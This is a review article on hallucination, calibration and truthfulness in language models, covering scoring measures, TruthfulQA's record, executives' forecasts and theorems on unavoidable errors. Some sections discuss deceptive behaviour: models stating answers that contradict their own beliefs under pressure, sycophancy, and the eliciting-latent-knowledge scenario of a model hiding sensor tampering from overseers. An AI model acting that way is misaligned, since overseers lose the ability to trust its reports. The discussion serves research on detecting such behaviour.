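# Hallucination, calibration and truthfulness in successive language models: predictions and measured record

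## What is being measured: accuracy, admitting ignorance, calibration and honesty

Large language models are computer programs that write text, answer questions and summarise documents. They sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as correct answers, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Since 2021 researchers, company heads and critics have disagreed about whether the problem would shrink as models grew more capable. Part of the disagreement arises because tests measure different behaviours, and the scores can move in opposite directions from one model to the next. A newer model may know more facts but guess just as readily when it doesn't know the answer. A model that answers a neutral question correctly may give a wrong answer when a user pushes for it.

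### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model can look up the answer only if the developer has connected it to a search engine or a set of documents. Otherwise it relies on what training stored in its numerical settings. A closed-book test allows no search and no documents.

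A language model can learn the form of a correct answer much more easily than its content. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. All three answers are well-formed dates because the training text contains many dates. The text may contain Kalai's birthday only once or not at all, and the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays.

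Developers build a model in stages. They first train a base model only to predict text. Preference tuning then shifts it towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. This turns it into an assistant that responds to requests, but it can also make the model's confidence match its accuracy less closely. Some models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. A model that learns at this stage to write out intermediate steps before it answers is called a reasoning model.

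Writing out intermediate steps can correct some errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Ordinary models process the word as a few tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as letters, which makes counting letters harder. Spelling the word out avoids this problem, but it can't supply a fact, such as a person's birthday, that was missing from the training text.

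### Hallucination: against a document or against the world

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Anyone who wants to count hallucinations must first decide what to check the statements against.

A summary can be checked against its source document alone. In an invented example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a news article reports that a company's revenue was $2.1 billion, below the analysts' forecast of $2.3 billion, but the model's summary has the company exceeding expectations. An answer to a question asked without a document must be checked against facts about the world. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the official record shows that Jon Fosse won.

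The two checks can produce opposite results for the same sentence. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify its reference, what the model can see of it, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Without these details, a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no definite meaning.

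The vocabulary is not settled either. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses "faithfulness hallucination" for a conflict with the input and "factuality hallucination" for a conflict with world knowledge. Other papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", and divide the cases differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data, so an error about the world does not by itself qualify. The paper gives the example of a model with training data ending in September 2023 that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris Games, this answer is false but still consistent with the training data, so the paper classes it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination.

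Bang and colleagues' distinction between inventions and out-of-date answers matters in practice because the two need different remedies. Training a model to decline when unsure prevents inventions without adding any knowledge, whereas correcting an out-of-date answer requires newer information. But to apply the distinction, an evaluator has to know what the training data contained, and they themselves have to assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. A test that compares answers with a list of correct ones needs no such assumption, and it marks an out-of-date answer wrong.

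The related word "confabulation" generally means an invented account of facts, sources or the model's own actions, with no evidence of intent to mislead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses it more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib may give the correct protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. The paper distinguishes confabulations from errors that a model repeats every time because its training data contained a common misconception.

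### Truthfulness and honesty

A false answer may come from a model that has the facts wrong, or from one that has them right and states something else. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate these cases with definitions that apply to every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

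An honest system with no false beliefs must be truthful. When a system states a falsehood, either it believed the falsehood or it said something it did not believe.

In the Olympics example, the model with the old data gives a false but honest answer. It answers Tokyo, which is wrong, but it would give the same answer to any neutral version of the question. Suppose a travel agency instructs the same model to promote Paris at all costs, and the model writes that the latest Summer Games took place in Paris. This answer is true and would be marked correct on a factual quiz, but it is dishonest because it contradicts what the model answers when asked neutrally.

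Whether a program has beliefs is disputed, and Evans and colleagues take no firm position on how to ascribe them. They prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because an inspector can check a statement against the world without access to the machine's internals. They also warn that rewarding honesty alone might train a system to sincerely believe convenient falsehoods. For testing purposes, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use the answer a model gives consistently when no one is pressing it to lie as a workable substitute for its belief. Sycophancy, the habit of shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want or believe, can be measured in much the same way, by asking a question with and without a hint of the user's preference or belief.

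These definitions are deliberately narrow. A true statement can still mislead, but Evans and colleagues leave misleading statements to a broader notion of truthfulness, for which they think precise standards are hard to write. They also note that a system that states nothing is perfectly truthful and honest. A useful test therefore has to record what a model gets right as well as what it avoids getting wrong.

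### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) survey the research on abstention, which they treat as one way to reduce hallucination. It is important to score abstention separately, as Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) do in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They grade answers to SimpleQA, their set of short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those on which it is not confident.

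Let c be the number of right answers, i the number of wrong ones, a the number of abstentions, and N the total, so that N = c + i + a. Four measures follow:

- Accuracy = c ÷ N
- Wrong-answer rate = i ÷ N
- Conditional hallucination rate = i ÷ (i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ N

The conditional hallucination rate measures how often the model answered wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes this figure as the "hallucination rate". Its net score is the Omniscience Index. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index, along with an instruction to the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The paper also allows a grade of partially correct. Such answers count in N and in the denominator of the conditional rate, but do not change the numerator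 of the net score.

Suppose a hypothetical model is asked 100 questions and gets 50 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 50% and its wrong-answer rate is 20%. Its conditional hallucination rate is 40%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it did not get right. Its net score is 50 − 20 = 30. The table compares this model with three variations.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong-answer rate | Conditional hallucination rate | Net score |
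|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 40% | 30 |
| Same knowledge, never declines | 55 | 45 | 0 | 45% | 100% | 10 |
| More knowledge, seldom declines | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12% | 60% | 68 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The model that never declines guesses on the 30 questions the original declined and gets five right. A ranking by accuracy would place it above the original, 55% to 50%, although it gives users more than twice as many wrong answers. The model with more knowledge gives fewer wrong answers than the original, 12 against 20, but its conditional hallucination rate is higher, at 60% against 40%. The wrong-answer rate shows how often a user will read something false, while the conditional rate is a better guide to what the model does when it doesn't know the answer.

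The net score also has a weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 in the ranking by Jackson and colleagues. The score also builds in a judgement about how bad an error is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. This is more than zero only if p is above k ÷ (1 + k). On an ordinary accuracy test k is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. The net score sets k at 1, so guessing raises it only when p is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in each test's instructions and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose 9 points.

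### Calibration

To act on such a threshold, a model needs some indication of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions each made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Likewise, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which weather forecasters give a 30% chance of rain.

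The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Within each bin the evaluator takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring the sign, and then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all answers:

Expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

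Suppose a second invented model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and another 50 at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 at the higher level and 0 at the lower. Each level has half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, compared with 0 for perfect calibration.

A model can have a low calibration error and still give poor answers. One that assigns 30% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 30 right has a calibration error of 0, despite making 70 mistakes. Another that gets 95 of 100 right but assigns only 60% confidence to each has an error of 0.35. Guo and colleagues (2017) found a similar contrast between two image-recognition networks. LeNet, a small network of an older design, was less accurate than the much deeper ResNet, but its average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while ResNet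 was considerably overconfident. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of image networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

Expected calibration error also doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time scores a perfect 0, but its confidence is useless for picking out the wrong answers. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as well, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

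### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model's confidence can mean several different quantities. Researchers derive it from token probabilities, from a percentage that the model states, or from the agreement among repeated answers.

A language model produces token probabilities as it writes. For an answer of several tokens, researchers combine them, for instance by taking their geometric mean so that long answers do not score lower merely because of their length. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) describes the raw values as often unreliable, because training fits them to predicting the next token and not to the correctness of a finished answer. A correct answer with several possible wordings may also have its probability split among them. Outsiders cannot always obtain the probabilities, because some companies give access only to a model's text, as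 *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out.

Any model that can write can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage. It can be asked for the percentage along with the question, or it can answer first and then estimate the probability that its answer is true. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported encouraging results with this two-step procedure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). But simply asking for a percentage can fail badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small assistant models of 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tend to report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong.

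Researchers measure agreement by asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers. Three different birthdays in three attempts strongly suggest that the model has not learned the date. Because the same answer can be worded in many ways, Farquhar and colleagues compare meanings. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that, in their method, software groups answers that mean the same thing and then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread that is zero when all the answers fall into one group and rises as they scatter. The method requires several runs per question and misses any error that the model repeats consistently, as it may with a popular misconception.

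Some procedures mix these sources. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the answer that most runs agree on and averages the confidence percentages the model stated in those runs, so its "self-consistency" figure depends partly on stated confidence.

Even within one method, the text placed before an answer can greatly change the measured confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They held each answer and its stated percentage fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers changed too. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757,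 moving from below the stated percentage's 0.702 to above it. The method with the better expected calibration error also switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Kim and Kang found the same sensitivity in four larger open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

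## What was predicted about machine truthfulness, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, language models were improving on most tests as developers made them larger. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) described a test on which larger models did worse, and predicted that size alone would do little to make models truthful. Researchers still use and repair that test, so the prediction can be checked. Many later forecasts came from company heads and their critics, who often gave a date but rarely said what they would measure.

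### Why a larger model might repeat more falsehoods

A model can give a false answer because it has learned too little from its training text. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, which answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123. The correct answer is 152,643. A model can also give a false answer because the falsehood is common in its training text, which Lin and colleagues call an imitative falsehood. A larger model reproduces the patterns of its training text more closely, so Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer mistakes like the multiplication but produce more imitative falsehoods.

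TruthfulQA tests language models with questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380 without trying them on the model, for a total of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Because "No comment" met that standard, they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

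The largest GPT-3, given instructions that encouraged truthfulness, had the best result. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. Those scores show what a careful person can find out, so they are not a fair comparison of what people and models can recall from memory.

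Within each family of models, the larger versions were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J, an open counterpart of GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than a version 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The researchers found the same downward trend on a multiple-choice version, where no model did significantly better than random guessing. A model cannot gain by being vague on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the smaller models' advantage did not come only from saying little of relevance.

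Another objection is that Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the altered questions, so the form of the questions was probably not the problem. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse on the original questions, although the researchers had not used those models to select them. They acknowledged that they could not rule out subtler weaknesses that further scaling might fix.

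"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" (2021) concluded that making GPT-3 five times larger was unlikely to improve its score on the TruthfulQA test dramatically. The paper expected more from instructions to be truthful and from further training, either on examples of truthful answers or on human feedback, perhaps combined with a search engine. This implies two testable predictions, that base models should improve little on the test as they grow and that further training should raise the score of a model of a given size.

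### TruthfulQA scores after 2021

The first newer models improved on GPT-3, but Lin and colleagues reported in an appendix that they were still far below the human baseline. In 2022, OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering, made false statements on 25% of the questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) offered a better check because it compared the same model before and after preference tuning. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice test, but it did much better after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference tuning. Both comparisons fit the 2021 prediction. The tuned model no longer chose the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, though it still chose Elvis Presley when the question described a singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor (the answer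 is Elvis Perkins). However, OpenAI did not check whether the tuning data contained questions from TruthfulQA, so some of the gain may have come from training on the test questions.

Preference tuning does not always make models more truthful. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models on the same 817 questions before and after tuning and reported that accuracy fell by an average of 25%, although the paper elsewhere describes the decline as slight. Most of the loss came from the supervised stage, in which a model learns to copy example answers, rather than the reinforcement learning that followed. People may prefer an answer for reasons other than its truth, so the effect probably depends on what the examples and ratings reward.

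The claim about size has held up less well. By 2025 the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often had the highest scores. The test's creators reported that base models also seemed to improve with size, rather than getting worse as they had in 2021. They added that base models still scored well below assistants that did about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, which supports the claim about further training.

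Once larger models did better on TruthfulQA, it became less clear what the test measured. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose and fell with general capability. Among assistants, the correlation between capability and multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores was 0.81. The test may have become another measure of knowledge. Alternatively, most developers may have already trained their models to avoid popular misconceptions, so that knowledge explained most of the remaining differences. A correlation across finished assistants cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing a model before and after tuning, as OpenAI did, is more informative.

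### Picking the right answer without seeing the question

Many of the later scores come from the multiple-choice version, which turned out to have a serious flaw. Lin and colleagues had written several wordings of the same false answer to recognise it in free text, and the multiple-choice version lists these wordings as separate options. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Since only one option can be correct, a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden.

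The test's creators responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the creators took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. The higher scores are weak evidence of this, because a random guess succeeds half the time with two options and about a fifth of the time with five.

The new version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on half of the answer pairs without the questions. It chose the correct answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a much simpler method. They fitted a basic statistical classifier to six features of each answer, including its length, number of negations and amount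 of hedging. The classifier labelled answers as correct or incorrect with 68.9% accuracy. The number of negations was the most useful cue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. A true answer to a question about a misconception is often some form of "no", so part of this cue comes from the subject and not from careless writing.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the answer pairs that most strengthened the pattern, refitting the classifier after each removal. Next they restored any pair that did not bring the pattern back, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. The classifier's AUROC was 0.715 on the full set and 0.528 on the remaining pairs, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But the procedure targets only six cues. Chandak and colleagues tried their question-blind training on another test, HellaSwag, and on a subset of it that other researchers had cleaned. Their model reached 87% on the original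 and 93% on the cleaned subset.

Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that sees both the question and the options may still rely on the question, so a shortcut in a test does not prove that ordinary models use it. The shortcuts are still a good reason not to read much into differences of a few points, and they affect other tests too. In HaluEval QA, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, the hallucinated ones average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues used six features to separate the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.973.

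The 2021 prediction was partly right. GPT-3's successors did need more than size, and the comparison of GPT-4 before and after tuning strongly supports further training as a remedy, although the data are unchecked. The expectation that size would bring little improvement held for GPT-4's base model but does not seem to have held for later ones. The evidence on later base models comes mainly from multiple choice, whereas Lin and colleagues treated written answers as the main test, so it does not settle how size affects written answers. A high TruthfulQA score is also weak evidence of accuracy on obscure facts. The test covers falsehoods that many people repeat, and a model that has learned to reject these may still invent obscure facts such as a person's birthday.

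### Models that know the answer but give another

Lin and colleagues expected models to repeat falsehoods from their training text. Other safety researchers worried that models might have the right answer but state something else. Giving a model more knowledge would not solve this problem and might make it harder to detect, because people are less able to check a system whose knowledge exceeds their own.

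*Truthful AI*, which appeared a month after TruthfulQA, was more a proposal than a forecast. Evans and colleagues wanted developers and regulators to hold systems to a standard that does not require proof of intent. A "negligent falsehood", in their terms, is roughly a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could have detected this. They also separated methods for making existing systems more truthful from research towards robustly truthful ones. A system that does well in ordinary use might still state falsehoods when they would benefit it, so a better average score would not be enough to show that developers had made it robustly truthful.

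Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the problem with a thought experiment. Engineers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and use it to choose actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever has really happened. To predict the picture correctly, the model has to represent the tampering internally, but the people watching the screen cannot see that tampering.

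Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a model to report what it knows even when the camera picture is misleading. Asking the model whether anyone has tampered with the cameras and rewarding true answers does not ensure this, because the people giving the rewards can recognise a true answer only when they can check it. In those cases, a model that reports what it has worked out gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would conclude from the picture, so training rewards both equally. Their answers differ only when the picture is misleading.

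Saying that a model "knows" something need not imply anything like human awareness. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a summary, posted by Gerlach, of a talk by Christiano, gives the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. Such a model may work out the positions and speeds of objects because this improves its predictions, even though nobody asked for them.

Researchers later created a small version of the problem for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to the models' internal activity. Probes in the middle layers could usually identify the correct answer even when the model wrote the wrong one. This supports the assumption that a model can hold information its answers contradict. It does not show how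 often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers had trained the contradiction in and knew where to look for it.

### Forecasts from executives and critics

Company heads talked mostly about factual errors, and in 2023 they had some grounds for optimism. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on its internal factuality tests. In June, a professor at a university in Delhi told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that an invented ingredient in a recipe would be a serious problem. According to Fortune (2023), Altman replied that OpenAI would get hallucinations to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years". His estimate corresponds to a date between December 2024 and June 2025.

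Basheer (2023), in *"We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem," Says Sam Altman*, gives a stronger version of Altman's remarks at the same university, in which OpenAI "will fix" the problem in perhaps a year or two. A large improvement would satisfy the forecast in Fortune, but it would not fulfill a promise to fix the problem. Fortune's version is safer to use because it quotes Altman at greater length and keeps his qualifications.

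Later in 2023, Altman said that developers could make a model say only what it was completely sure of, but that it would then lose the "magic" people like (ITPro, *OpenAI's Sam Altman*). So he did not want models to achieve a low error rate by declining most questions. A fair test of his forecast has to count abstentions as well as wrong answers.

In April 2024 Raza Habib, a former Google AI researcher, gave a shorter deadline. Fortune reported his forecast under the headline *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). "Solvable" is a weaker claim than "solved", because it could mean only that someone has found a method. Habib also doubted that the problem had to be solved for models to be useful. He told Fortune that models would need to propose strange and novel ideas to create new knowledge, provided that something could filter the ideas afterwards.

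Some forecasts are too vague to check. In *Mustafa Suleyman: Agents of action*, the head of Microsoft's AI division wrote that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" in 2025, which almost any progress would make true.

In November 2024, ITC.ua (2024) reported, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, described systems that break a problem into steps and said that longer "thinking" might produce better answers. In February 2026 he told CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* called this false, but allowed that he may have meant that hallucinations had become much rarer. Taken literally, the claim is false if any current model invents a fact, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasted it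 with a test in which the best system still hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Testing the milder claim requires a comparison with earlier models. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run their models on, so Huang had a commercial interest in the answer.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, took the opposite view in 2023. "This isn't fixable," she said, because the technology does not suit the uses that companies propose for it. Her claim has no deadline, and refuting it would take a general-purpose model that answers freely and almost never invents anything. A lower error rate, or a system that is reliable in one narrow use, would not be enough.

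Her remark appears on a play-money prediction market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, whose creator said they would judge the outcome. At one point traders put the chance of a fix at 8%. Because they were judging whether the problem would be gone, they could have expected large improvements and still thought a fix unlikely.

### What would settle the forecasts

Testing forecasts about factual error requires asking earlier and later models the same questions, comparing their responses with reference answers, and counting abstentions separately. Testing forecasts about deception requires some evidence of what the model would otherwise say, such as its answer to a neutral version of the question or a signal in its internal activity. Progress on factual error does not imply progress on deception, or vice versa.

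| Forecast or concern | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023: hallucinations much reduced by mid-2025 | Far fewer wrong answers than the models of June 2023 gave to the same questions, without many more abstentions | Similar wrong-answer rates, or a fall that comes mainly from declining to answer |
| Habib, 2024: solvable by April 2025 | A method, known by then, that nearly eliminates hallucinations in ordinary tasks | No such method by that date |
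| Bender, 2023: not fixable | Inventions that persist in general use despite years of work | A general-purpose model that answers freely and almost never invents |
| Huang, 2026: no longer hallucinating | Error rates too low to notice in normal use | Leading models of early 2026 that regularly state falsehoods |
| Evans and colleagues, 2021: systems may state falsehoods they could recognise | Models that contradict their own neutral answers when they have a reason to | Models that keep to their neutral answers under pressure |
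| Christiano and colleagues, 2021: models may know things they do not report | Internal signals that identify the truth when the stated answer is false | Stated answers that match those signals even where people cannot check them |

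## What theory says about whether false answers can be avoided

Bender's claim that hallucination cannot be fixed and Altman's forecast of rapid improvement were both judgements about existing technology. Other researchers have tried to prove what language models can and cannot do. Some of their theorems apply only to base models, while others apply to any computer program that must answer every question. Under most of the proofs, a model could still avoid false answers by declining to answer, although several of the papers have titles suggesting that false answers are unavoidable.

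### Facts that appear only once in the training text

Two years before they co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a minimum error rate for certain base models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The theorem covers only facts that follow no pattern, which they call arbitrary, such as what a woman called Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has not read this fact cannot work it out from others. The theorem does not cover facts such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model that has learned how numbers are ordered can work out even if that comparison never appeared in its training text.

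They assumed that the training text contains no errors, the world does not change, and each document states at most one arbitrary fact, all of which favour the model. They also assumed that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement much more likely than another.

Kalai and Vempala's proof starts by estimating how much the training text leaves out. It uses the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. This method takes the share of training examples that appear exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. It works because an example removed at random from the training text is missing from what remains only if it appeared once.

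Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of a person's birthday. Because this share is 20%, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be new to the model. If a base model is calibrated, about 20% of the birthday statements it generates will also be about birthdays it has not seen. It has no information about these dates, so it gets about one in 365 of them right, and about 19.9% of all its birthday statements are false.

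The full result allows for imperfect calibration and for chance. With a probability of at least 99%, for n training documents:

Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7 ÷ √n

For lunches, the third term is tiny because the possible combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber the real ones. But for birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300 ÷ 364, or 0.82, which is too large for the formula to guarantee any errors. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a version that replaces this term with 2 ÷ 364 and also covers questions and "I don't know" answers. In the example above, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%, minus any miscalibration.

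The minimum error rate depends on calibration. A program that only repeated its training text would never state a falsehood under these assumptions, but it would assign zero probability to the 20% of statements that are new. This would make it miscalibrated enough to reduce the minimum error rate to zero. Kalai and Vempala therefore warned against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Further training can reduce hallucinations while making calibration worse. OpenAI measured a loss of calibration in GPT-4 after such training, although the test used multiple-choice questions.

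In this theorem, a model is calibrated if it writes certain statements about as often as they occur in real text. This definition does not cover the percentages a model gives when asked how sure it is. A model that declines to name unknown birthdays is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, but it may still estimate very accurately how likely it is to be right.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that the general minimum could not be much higher. They described a simple program that repeats known facts and mixes in random unseen statements at the Good-Turing rate. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once.

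Later work casts doubt on using the formula to predict a particular model's error rate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested it experimentally and found that the strength of each term varied considerably with the model's type and size and with the data. They claimed only a qualitative relationship between facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) pointed out that a version of the theorem with weaker assumptions guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in real text.

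The formula has no term for model size. More training text may repeat some facts that were rare before, but it also adds new facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears only once however large the collection grows. Larger base models should therefore still make errors about obscure facts.

The theorem sets no such minimum for facts that appear repeatedly. Books and articles usually appear in several catalogues and reference lists, yet the language models of 2023 were notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggested that those models may have lacked the capacity to store so many details, in which case larger models should invent fewer references. They also found no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because its statements can be checked against the document.

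### From recognising valid answers to producing them

The 2023 theorem covered one type of fact. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to errors in general by comparing the tasks of producing and recognising valid text. They showed that a base model must produce errors if it is bad at recognising valid text.

Their recognition test consists half of real training text, which they assume is valid, and half of errors chosen at random. Let V be the set of valid texts, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. The base model serves as the judge. If it gives a text a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, the text counts as accepted, and otherwise as rejected. The paper proves that:

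Error rate in producing text ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising valid text − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here δ, a limited measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and the share of real text they make up.

The factor of two comes from adding two kinds of mistake:

- Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of all the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what it writes.
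- Suppose the judge also rejects a tenth of real text. If δ is zero, the model gives a tenth of its total probability to rejected texts. The valid texts among them can account for at most |V| ÷ |E| of this, so errors make up the rest.

In this example the judge is wrong on 10% of the whole test, so the model must err at least 20% of the time, less the correction terms. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The first correction is then 2 ÷ 364, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 19.5%, less δ.

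Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small in a base model. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the accepted texts, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Training for better prediction should already have made this simple correction. Training for other goals may undo the correction, so the argument does not apply to finished assistants.

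The inequality relates two error rates but does not give a value for either, so it cannot be used to predict how often a particular model will hallucinate. It is more useful for sorting errors by cause. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model cannot reliably finish both "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", because both prompts end in "out of". Its error rate on this pair is at least 50%. A model that uses the whole sentence can get both right.

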